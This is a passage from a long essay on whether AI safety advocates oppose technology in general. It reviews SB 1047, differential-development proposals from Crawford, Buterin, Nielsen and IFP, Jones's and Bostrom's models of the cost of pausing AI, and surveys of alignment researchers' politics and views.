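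The evidence for that reading is poor. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days before Altman returned and had himself publicly favoured slowing AI down, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI later hired to investigate concluded that neither product safety nor the pace of development was the reason. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Her complaint involves safety, but it is about honesty, and a director who wanted AI as soon as possible could have made it. Even so, many people in Silicon Valley believed that a few effective altruists had nearly destroyed a $90 billion company, and they were less inclined to trust the next proposal from effective altruists.

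The next important proposal was SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computer operations to train, plus expensive modifications of such models. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster, but it didn't require anyone to pause development.

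Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, and many of their arguments concerned start-ups and open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't shut down a copy on a stranger's computer or know what the stranger will do with it. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, but developers still worried about liability for other people's modifications. This was a reasonable objection to a particular clause. Some opponents also claimed, wrongly, that founders could go to prison for failing to predict a misuse. Under the early text, they could face perjury charges for lying to the state, and Wiener later removed that provision.

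OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although Andreessen's bootlegger theory implies that the largest AI companies should have welcomed it as protection from smaller rivals. Anthropic concluded, after amendments it had asked for, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk supported the bill. The theory fits this case badly, but it could still be true of AI regulation in general, because the companies might have liked a different law that suited them better.

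The comparison with environmental review is harder to dismiss, because "reasonable care" is a phrase for courts to interpret, and cautious lawyers could have turned a short safety plan into a long one. The bill's supporters could reply that only a handful of very rich companies would have had to write one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so nobody found out who was right. He objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were. He didn't argue that regulation was an attack on progress, and he said that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

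## 2023 to 2026: supporting technology in general while restraining AI

In 2023, as accelerationists and AI safety campaigners traded insults, several writers who liked technology but worried about AI tried to work out a policy that reflected both their enthusiasm and their concern. Most of them drew on differential technological development, an idea from Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value. But he thought people could change the order in which technologies arrived, for instance by speeding up research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The writers who adopted his idea disagree about who should decide which technologies count as protective.

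### What to speed up, what to slow, and who decides

Jason Crawford wants technologists to look for the risks of AI so that they can fix them, and he doesn't want to slow anything as an end in itself. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, he points out that engineers used to learn about dangers from accidents. The first cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage. During the twentieth century people came to expect tests before a product went on sale, and Crawford counts this as progress, just like the products themselves. He would let companies introduce AI step by step, as the US Department of Transportation did with self-driving cars. He fears an agency that demands proof of safety before it approves any system, because he thinks this is how nuclear power stalled.

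Crawford also has a tactical reason. Because the public is already worried, he expects governments to adopt someone else's plan if technologists don't offer one that lets AI development continue. He recognizes that safety campaigners can be unreasonable. In the 1820s, for example, before any passenger locomotive service existed, a British critic hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

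Solutionism works well when a solution arrives in time. Engineers can learn from a crash in which a faulty self-driving car kills a few people, but nobody could learn from an AI that killed everyone. Crawford wants safety work to come before deployment, so a consistent solutionist would seem to have to accept some delay if researchers don't know how to make a very powerful system safe.

Vitalik Buterin answered Andreessen's manifesto more directly in his essay "My techno-optimism", which 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, dates to late 2023. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls his position decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He would speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and be much more careful with superintelligent AI. He worries as much about who controls the defences as about the attacks,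 because a world government that prevented every disaster could become a permanent tyranny. He therefore prefers defences that individuals, towns and small countries can run themselves.

In January 2025 Buterin proposed two measures for AI itself, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). The first was legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI. The second, which he would turn to only if liability proved too weak, was a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90-99% in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would need regular signatures from international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government couldn't switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. Although Buterin believes in decentralisation, this proposal would create an enormous central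 power, and the pause would also stop chips used to design drugs.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the plan depends on Buterin's followers building only technologies that meet his criteria and giving social approval to others who do the same. This habit would have to continue long after their deaths, perhaps to the year 2200. Religions and markets have lasted that long, but few new ideas do. People can also turn defensive technology to other purposes. Ukraine, which had no real navy, used cheap weapons to destroy much of Russia's Black Sea fleet, and Buterin has warned that an engineer who builds weapons for one war can't know how people will use them in the next.

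In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis. Much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI, and he had written a book about neural networks, but he later considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and even taking the book offline. He was afraid of "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, inexpensive instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but an atomic bomb would also have sounded impossible to anyone who didn't know the physics, since it consists of inert pieces of metal that explode when brought together in the right way.

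Whether something is a recipe for ruin can depend on the order in which things are invented. A pathogen that would devastate one population may hardly affect another that is already immune, which is a good reason to develop defences early. But Nielsen thinks some recipes may have no defence, and that people could then protect themselves only by suppressing the branch of science that leads to them. He expects such recipes to be discovered much sooner with superintelligence.

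This makes him doubt that alignment would be enough. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly could still kill many people if its owner were Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction. He has similar doubts about brain-computer interfaces and enhancing human intelligence, which some AI safety people want to speed up. They might help against a rogue AI but could also give new abilities to people who want to do harm. He wants better institutions to decide such questions, because he thinks the existing ones will probably let people discover recipes for ruin.

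Of these writers, Nielsen comes closest to fearing technology in general. For a time he doubted whether he should work on science at all, yet he says he would leave the problem to later generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. His belief in recipes for ruin rests partly, he admits, on intuitions that physicists and chemists acquire from their training and economists usually lack, and a sceptic need not share them.

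### The Launch Sequence

In August 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy helped to found, published *The Launch Sequence*, which turned these ideas into specific proposals, nine for science and seven for security. One science proposal would create a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to help train AI to find new antibiotics. Another would open up the American drug regulator's knowledge of why medicines failed. The security proposals include using AI to repair widely used open-source software, looking for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material, and protecting AI systems from theft by foreign governments.

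IFP's foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, says that differential technological development is incomplete because it considers the risks of new technologies but not their benefits. It cites a list of achievable medical technologies, such as malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that together could save about 3.6 million lives a year. IFP wants the American government to fund useful research that companies have little reason to do. It proposes fewer restrictions, but it supports export controls on China and wants companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers.

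The reason for the DNA rule is that some defences spread more slowly than others. Once AI finds a security flaw in a program, its owners can often distribute a fix quickly. But a vaccine or an air-disinfecting lamp has to reach people physically, and a bad pandemic could spread faster. IFP therefore thinks speeding up defences may be sufficient in cybersecurity but not in parts of biology.

By March 2026, IFP was claiming some success. It said Caleb Watney's proposal for "X-Labs", which would fund whole research organisations rather than only individual scientists' projects, had inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme and a bipartisan bill. A philanthropic fund was preparing to buy technical documents on drugs from companies. These programmes are at least consistent with IFP's aims, though think tanks often claim credit for such things. IFP was also offering authors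 $10,000 for each new proposal it published, and its advisers included a co-founder of OpenAI.

alejoacelas (2025), in *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that they might recognise some of the authors, including Miles Brundage, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI, and Sella Nevo, who works on AI security at the research organisation RAND. People concerned about the dangers of AI are evidently willing to put their names to plans for faster technological progress. This isn't a measure of how common the attitude is, because IFP chose the contributors and would hardly have invited anyone who wanted less science.

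### Licensing, open models and a pause

Vaccines and secure software are easy to agree about. The quarrels begin with policies that would restrict AI itself.

Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission to train or release any model whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. IFP accepts the criticism that such rules are "brittle, top-down control". Like Yudkowsky's cap on computing power, a licensing threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, and regulators would then have to license more people. Supporters of licensing can reply that the alternatives act too late. Buterin's liability rules, for instance, would do little to deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for.

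Open models suit Buterin's wish for decentralisation because they stop a few companies from controlling AI and give defenders everywhere the same tools. But nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. IFP complains that AI safety researchers have an "instinct towards nonproliferation" and do too little to prepare for a world in which dangerous abilities spread anyway. Even if that is right, how quickly those abilities spread still matters. A year's warning could be enough to repair important software, though probably not to install better air filters in every school. Releasing an open model could therefore be good for computer security and bad for biosecurity, and the developer can't limit the release to one field.

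They disagree most about pausing AI development. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause, and Buterin wants the means to impose one in an emergency. Crawford wants to identify risks without slowing or stopping progress. IFP cites the calls for a pause that followed GPT-4 as an example of policies that don't take the harm of stalled progress seriously enough.

### If AI becomes the main source of growth

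People who want AI slowed often say that they love technology and are making a single exception. Their opponents reasonably reply that the exception keeps getting bigger. Simple economic models suggest that AI able to do human work could make the economy grow about ten times faster. AI would then account for most new inventions and most improvements in living standards, so stopping it would stop nearly all other technological progress. Someone who wanted to pause electricity in 1880 could have truthfully called it just one technology among many, but the pause would also have held up the refrigerator, the radio and the computer.

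Like Pinker's complaint about doomerism, this objection is about consequences, so liking other technologies doesn't answer it. If AI does more of the world's research each year, the objection will get stronger, and it will become harder to support both a long pause and rapid growth unless the growth can come from existing AI.

Some people expect economic growth above 5% a year even if AI systems became no more intelligent after 2027, because companies would still be adapting existing systems to robots and other uses. One of them predicts that robots will take over at least a tenth of today's manual labour by 2030 even if a pause begins by 2027. Sceptics doubt that robots will do so, with or without a pause. They add that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of specialised chips, which robot makers also need. A shortage of training data holds robotics back more than a shortage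 of chips does, so a pause would slow robots less than chatbots. But one way to get that data is to simulate a robot's movements, which takes a lot of computing power. How much a pause would slow robotics therefore depends on which chips it restricts, and the predictions on both sides are little better than guesses.

Supporters of a pause also argue that society can recover from a delay but not from extinction, since it can still build advanced AI after waiting five years. This is true of society as a whole, but not of a person who dies during those five years of a disease that AI would have cured, which is Andreessen's complaint about delay. The argument also assumes that the pause will end. If AI would have raised growth from 2% to 10%, a thirty-year ban would leave people with about one-eleventh of the income they could have had.

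### Whether humanity's replacement would matter

Some opponents of a pause make a separate argument, that what matters could survive the end of the human species. They compare this to the spread of farming, which could have looked like the end of the world to a tribe of hunter-gatherers. Farmers brought slavery and large-scale war and wiped out whole cultures, but other people went on living, falling in love and having adventures. On this view, digital people could one day do most of these things, and caring only about humans would be as narrow as caring only about one tribe. People can make this argument without wanting a massacre. They may expect humans and AIs to live together peacefully, and think it would be a tragedy if they didn't.

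The comparison is unfair to the hunter-gatherers. Those whom farmers killed or enslaved had good reason to resist, and they did not benefit from the happiness of people who lived thousands of years later. Farmers were certainly conscious, but nobody knows whether the AIs that replaced humanity would be. If they weren't, there would be no love or adventure left in the world.

AI safety's founders wouldn't object to digital people as such. Bostrom counted simulated minds as people in "Astronomical Waste", and the young Yudkowsky would have accepted humanity's replacement until he stopped trusting a superintelligence to care about what was right. The argument about replacement therefore depends partly on what the AIs would be like. It is also a moral disagreement about how much existing people should count, and people who are very fond of technology are on both sides.

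### The cost of a five-year delay

A rough calculation with assumed inputs illustrates the economic loss that a pause's safety benefits would have to outweigh. Suppose AI would raise annual growth in income per person from 2% to 10%, and a pause delays this by five years. When the pause ends, income per person is e^(−0.08 × 5), or about 0.67, times what it would have been without the pause, and it stays about a third lower from then on.

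Suppose also that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount. Having a third less income then lowers welfare by 0.4 units in each later year. If being alive is worth 6 units a year on the same scale, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.4/6, or about 6.7 percentage points. It would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but not if it cut it from 5% to 1%.

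This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Twenty years of 10% growth would give people more to enjoy, which would add 2 units to the value of being alive, bringing it to 8, and lower the break-even point to 5 percentage points. Medical progress raises the break-even point. If AI would also halve a death rate of 1% a year, a five-year wait would give each person an extra 2.5% chance of dying, and the break-even point would rise from 6.7 to roughly 9 points. For someone who thinks a world of AIs without humans would be half as good as one with them, extinction would destroy only 3 units of value, and the break-even point doubles to about 13.

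The logarithm is also questionable, because it implies that doubling a billionaire's income does as much good as doubling a cleaner's. Welfare could instead be set at 7 − 1/c, where c is income as a multiple of today's. Being alive today is still worth 6, but welfare stays below 7 however rich people become. Once AI has made people ten times richer, losing a third of their income lowers their welfare by only about 0.05 units, so reducing the risk by less than one percentage point is enough to justify the pause.

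### Jones on growth and extinction

The growth rates and the figure of 6 come from *The A.I. Dilemma* by the economist Charles Jones (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Estimates of what Americans will pay for safety imply that they value a year of life at around $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

In Jones's first model, people choose how long to run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. They should keep running it as long as the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life is smaller than the growth. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If welfare is logarithmic, they run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, but take a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't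 start at all. If welfare is instead 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, and the risk is 1%, they stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and taken a 4% chance of extinction. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", so the main result is how much the answer changes with the assumptions.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts AI and risks immediate extinction, or never adopts it. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. Welfare is nearly logarithmic when γ is close to 1 and follows a formula like 7 − 1/c when γ is 2.

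| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth isn't worth an 8% risk of extinction, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years makes a risk of more than one in four acceptable. The model treats an individual's death and everyone's extinction as the same sort of loss, so longer lives can compensate for the danger. If AI mainly made people richer, an enthusiast for growth could have good reason to reject it at quite low levels of risk, so the case for developing AI quickly depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

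Poor people should also accept more risk than rich people, since extra income benefits them more. This result is awkward for AI safety researchers in California and London, who may be right about the danger and still choose a more cautious policy than a farmer in Malawi would want.

Giving more weight to future generations doesn't always lower the acceptable risk of extinction in Jones's model. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future generations count for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because future people would live longer too. Many readers will see this as a reason to distrust the model. Jones notes that the model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He adds that many people would not, and that this could justify more caution.

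Jones compares using AI with doing without it, which isn't the choice most supporters of a temporary pause have in mind. He notes that it may be best to wait while safety research is still lowering the risk. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Tom Houlden extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his original code, and in the corrected version a pause was the best choice in some cases.

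### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

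The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, even someone who would accept a 97% risk may do better to wait. Suppose that 2.5% of people die each year and that research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research lowers it by five points, which far outweighs the deaths in that year. After about nine years, the risk is about 19%. Another year would lower it by slightly less than two points, while about 2% of people would miss a very long life they would otherwise have had, so it is better to launch then. If the risk had started at 10%, it would have been better to launch at once.

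Bostrom finds that waiting a few years to launch is usually best, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very slow research can also favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little. People who value the near future more than the distant future should generally wait longer, at least if AI only lengthens their lives. If AI would also make life much better, the same preference can favour a shorter wait.

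Bostrom also thinks the time to pause is after a company has built a superintelligent system but before it deploys it widely. Researchers could then study that system and would probably learn quickly for a few months. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up AI development to reach that stage sooner. Campaigners who want an immediate halt can reasonably object that the system might be too dangerous to study, and that a company that had just won the race to build it might not stop. Bostrom acknowledges the related problem that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

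Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper under a heading with the words "we should go for it". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the heading leaves out most of the paper's conditions. But critics of AI development read the paper in much the same way. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds its accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people should usually want an earlier launch than younger people, but Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

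Bostrom's result gives no weight to future generations, which is its most important limit. "Astronomical Waste", which did count them, implied that even an enormous delay could be worthwhile for a small reduction in risk. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse this perspective too, but that the work "might never get done". One commenter objected that the interests of existing people obviously shouldn't be the basis for society's decisions. One reply was that voters and governments use an even narrower basis, since they care little about foreigners, let alone people who won't be born for millennia. That describes politics fairly, but it doesn't make the narrower view right. Many existing people also want the world to continue after they die, which a calculation about their own lifespans leaves out.

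Under Bostrom's model, people who want AI slowed have a selfish reason to want faster medical progress. If doctors could greatly slow aging without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting for it. He imagines a treatment that reduces age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to spend 50 years making superintelligence safe, because people would face less risk of death over the whole wait than over ten years at today's death rates.

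## 2024 to 2026: what AI safety researchers say about themselves

A person can consistently want most technologies to advance faster and AI to advance more slowly, but that doesn't show how many safety researchers do. The views of LessWrong readers and effective altruists don't show it either, because most of them don't work in AI safety. Since 2023, several surveys and sets of interviews have covered people who do. The questions were mainly about AI, politics and personality, so the answers are only indirect evidence of attitudes to technology in general.

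### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

The software company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in the spring of 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, while only four respondents called themselves conservative. The others held a wide range of views, and a significant number wrote in their own labels.

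The company ran a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work, and about 80% of them were progressive. Alignment researchers therefore seem more politically mixed than the effective altruism movement, which many of them come from, though both groups have almost no conservatives.

The survey also measured three kinds of moral concern. The researchers scored very low on traditionalism, which meant respect for authority, loyalty and established customs. They scored high on compassion, which covered empathy, fairness and care for vulnerable people. Liberty meant individual freedom, resistance to excessive government control and the right to personal wealth. Liberty scores formed roughly a bell curve, leaning slightly towards the high end, and were higher on average than the effective altruists' scores.

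The low score for traditionalism makes it less likely that safety researchers dislike technology because it upsets settled ways of life. It has no bearing on other reasons that a progressive could easily hold, such as distrust of large companies or a wish to protect nature.

Compared with the general population, the researchers were more open to new ideas and experiences, more conscientious and more extraverted. They were also more neurotic, which in psychology means more sensitive to negative emotion. Fewer than 15% had a strong appetite for risk. These traits are not opinions about technology, although a critic could attribute the researchers' fear of AI to neuroticism, and a defender could argue that people who enjoy novelty are unlikely to oppose technology. The comparison is also imperfect because the figures for the general population came from the paper that first tested the personality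 questionnaire, whose subjects were probably older and less male than alignment researchers.

Berg and colleagues report no result on nuclear power, housing or economic growth. More than 60% of respondents agreed with the most relevant statement in the survey, "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Elsewhere in the write-up, Berg and colleagues round this up to about two-thirds.

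The wording would suit both a researcher who wants companies to agree among themselves to train their largest models more slowly and one who wants a worldwide ban with inspectors. Berg and colleagues suggest following up by asking researchers how they would react to a government-enforced pause. The answers could be quite different, since many respondents value liberty.

There is some evidence that people's views on a pause are related to how much they value liberty. AE Studio trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict each person's answers from their personality and values. The person's liberty score was the most useful single predictor of their answer to the statement about a pause. Presumably the people who valued liberty most were the least keen on a pause, but a ranking of predictors doesn't show the direction of the effect. Another sample might also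 put a different trait first, because this one had only about 125 people and the program used many traits.

### Supporting a slowdown while doing research that could speed AI up

Survey respondents generally disagreed with two statements about how alignment research relates to "capabilities" research, which makes AI more powerful. According to the first, nobody should do alignment research that has "some probability" of also making AI more capable. According to the second, a person can't pursue both kinds of research at once, because their goals are incompatible. If a majority rejected these statements and a majority wanted AI slowed or paused, some respondents must have held both views.

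Almost any discovery about how AI works has "some probability" of helping someone improve it, so a researcher who agreed with the first statement would have to give up most experiments. The respondents' answers are therefore not necessarily hypocritical. Berg and colleagues think respondents saw capabilities research as already moving so fast that alignment research would hardly speed it up.

Suppose a project reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but brings powerful AI forward by a day, and each extra day of preparation reduces the chance by 0.005 points. The project then does twenty times as much good as harm. A one-year pause would reduce the chance by about 1.8 points, so a researcher who accepted these numbers should both carry out the project and support the pause.

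Ajeya Cotra, who was working on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, defended a similar position in *Big Picture AI Safety*, FAR AI's collection of interviews. She objected to work that makes AI more powerful without making it easier to understand or control, but favoured work that greatly improves understanding and control, even though much of it will speed up progress somewhat. She compared AI developers to drivers in a foggy landscape with piles of gold, hidden spikes and a cliff at the end. She said that clearing the fog lets them drive faster towards the gold, but that they were already heading for the cliff.

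The estimate of a single day is the weak point. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique made chatbots much more useful and helped start the commercial boom. If a typical alignment project brought powerful AI forward by a month, it would do more harm than good on the numbers above. Researchers can cite such work against the charge that they are anti-technology, but campaigners for a pause may see it as part of the problem.

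The respondents also expected their colleagues to see alignment and capabilities as incompatible, but most did not. If people in the field overestimate its hostility to capabilities research, outsiders who learn about it from a few outspoken members could easily do the same.

### Who answered AE Studio

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong, so an alignment researcher at a university or government institute who never read the site had little chance of taking part. Most respondents were under 30, 84% were men, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

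For each respondent doing funded alignment work, the company gave $40 to an AI safety organisation of the respondent's choice. Its listed donations total $3,720, which implies that 93 of about 125 respondents qualified. About a quarter of the "alignment researchers" in the headline results may therefore have been students, volunteers or people between grants.

Including the 32 people who didn't qualify could greatly affect the result on slowing AI. Suppose 80 of the 125 respondents, or 64%, agreed with the statement. Support among the other 93 would be 52% if all 32 had agreed and 86% if none had. Berg and colleagues tried stricter rules for excluding people and found no statistically significant effect on their key results, so neither extreme is likely.

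One LessWrong reader, who had abandoned an AE Studio questionnaire partway through, suspected that the sample was mostly junior and that many of the "leaders" ran small, informal groups. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample received funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed some two dozen organisations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. But one respondent from Anthropic is weak evidence about Anthropic's other safety staff, and Google DeepMind isn't on the list.

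Sixty-three of the 93 donations went to AI Safety Camp and MATS, which both train newcomers. This fits the reader's suspicion but is only weak evidence for it, because experienced researchers might also think that training is the best use of $40.

Answers from early 2024 would be out of date even if the sample had been perfect. Most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years, and they answered before AI agents had broken into a real company or OpenAI had paused training its models. Some may now want a slowdown more urgently, while others may have joined an AI company and changed their minds.

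### Smaller samples and selected guests

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

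The survey included very few safety researchers. The published shares of academics, industry staff, safety researchers and others match whole numbers of people if the total is 86, but not if it is 111. A total of 86 would include eight safety researchers. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered the questions about AI. One person's answer could therefore change a percentage by 14 points.

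Field asked when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The safety researchers mostly chose "Eventually, but not soon". They could have chosen "Never", so this answer suits people who want the technology but are afraid of getting it too early. Their average agreement that existing methods could produce AGI was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. This greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean they like the technology more, because it could also make someone more frightened of it.

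Field also asked respondents whether they agreed with the statement "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". Only 17% of all respondents did. Disagreement was strongest in industry, where the average was 1.86, compared with 2.14 among safety researchers and 2.29 among academics. This is evidence against the view that engineers resent safety work. But the statement combines two claims, so someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is well worth the delay has no good way to answer it.

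*Big Picture AI Safety*, FAR AI's report on 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024, shows how much senior people in the field disagreed about slowing AI. When discussing how to prevent disaster, three advocated some kind of slowdown and one opposed it. Three counted campaigning for a pause among the field's mistakes. Seven stressed the need for regulation, and two were unenthusiastic about it. Each count includes only the people who raised the subject. The interviews included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, whose staff would probably have been more pessimistic.

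The interviewees' reasons are more informative than the counts. Alex Turner said he would prefer AI to naturally advance more slowly, but he opposed a pause because he thought it was a panicked response to baseless theories. Nora Belrose feared extreme inequality more than an AI takeover, and wanted more open-source AI so that ordinary people would share in its power. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, said the conflict was between the AGI companies and everyone else, and denied that it was "tech people against the world". Jamie Bernardi thought the field had neglected policy for years partly because rationalists mistrusted governments.

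Several interviewees criticised their own field for doing too much to advance AI. Concern about safety helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five people thought the existence of these companies was probably bad. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". A movement generally averse to technology would be unlikely to have helped create these companies, though the interviewees who regret this may be right.

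A more recent survey covered people with more influence. In February 2026, 59 guests at the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Half of them thought AGI was more likely than not by 2033.

The guests were more worried about how people would use AI than the doomer stereotype suggests. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average they wanted slightly less work on takeover by AI itself, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. They also wanted more work on "better futures", meaning how good life will be if humanity survives. The survey had no separate category for a pause, and one guest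 complained that slowing AI deserved one, along with much more money.

Other members of the field objected to the guest list. One estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. He argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures to read, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that guests had voted on which memos to feature and that many had probably answered before reading them. Another critic listed five groups that such an event might miss, including pause campaigners, academic machine learning researchers and people close to Anthropic. One guest thought that roughly half of these groups were decently represented. The survey is therefore better evidence about one influential network than about the whole field.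 It also had no questions about other technologies.

### What a low-status label does to the answers

The journalist Jasmine Sun conducted long off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading AI companies. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that some were libertarians, some were leftists and some didn't care about politics. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Many expected young people to have trouble finding work.

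She interviewed AI researchers in general, and perhaps only some of them worked on safety. Her interviews still show that people can fear a technology they have chosen to build. Some thought the eventual benefits, such as cures for diseases, would justify the harm along the way. Others thought somebody would build superintelligence anyway, or wanted to secure money for their families before the disruption came.

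Sun says "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. People imagine that a doomer would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone farming. She worries that the insult drives talented young people away from safety work. But she thinks technical safety research has suffered less than policy and journalism, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton share the researchers' concerns.

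If she is right, the label gives researchers another reason to exaggerate their enthusiasm for technology in surveys. It could also change who works in the field, since people who mind the insult may leave, and those who remain may be unusually confident, unusually frightened or both. An anonymous questionnaire would reduce the exaggeration but would still miss the people who had left.

### Are safety advocates more pro-technology than the public?

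Some defenders of the field claim that AI safety advocates are broadly more pro-technology than the average person. They mention advocates' support for nuclear power, vaccines and self-driving cars, and cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but the comparison also requires data on the average person's views.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents from six states, by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Of the voters in the national results, 36% saw AI as "a big threat", 35% as "concerning", 21% as "intriguing" and only 8% as "exciting". The institute campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, so it had an interest in finding public hostility to AI. But several respondents complained that the questions favoured the AI industry.

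This is a poor baseline for attitudes to technology. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% would probably choose "a big threat", even if he used chatbots every day and wanted many more nuclear reactors built. On this question, safety researchers might look more anti-technology than the public simply because they think AI is more powerful than most people do.

Alignment researchers' support for slowing AI also seems close to the public's. After the pause letter of 2023, a YouGov poll found that 58% to 61% of Americans, depending on the wording, supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. The figure for alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey a year later was just over 60%, though the questions weren't identical. If alignment researchers are unusual, it is more likely to be in their reasons or in their opinions of other technologies.

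Toscano and Stone also tested quotations from well-known people without naming the speakers. Voters agreed by 38% to 18% with Sam Altman's statement that AI would speed up science and that "Scientific progress is the biggest driver of overall progress". They split almost evenly, 32% to 31%, on Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation. Many safety researchers would probably accept Altman's point about science and reject Andreessen's about AI. But Altman also promises enormous gains from AI in his quotation, so someone who loves science and fears AI might not know how to respond.

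The wording of a question affects even simple measures of worry. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effect on society and 21% had little concern. When asked about its effect on their own lives, 35% were highly concerned and 36% had little concern. Surveying researchers about society and the public about their own lives would therefore produce a large difference even if the two groups felt the same.

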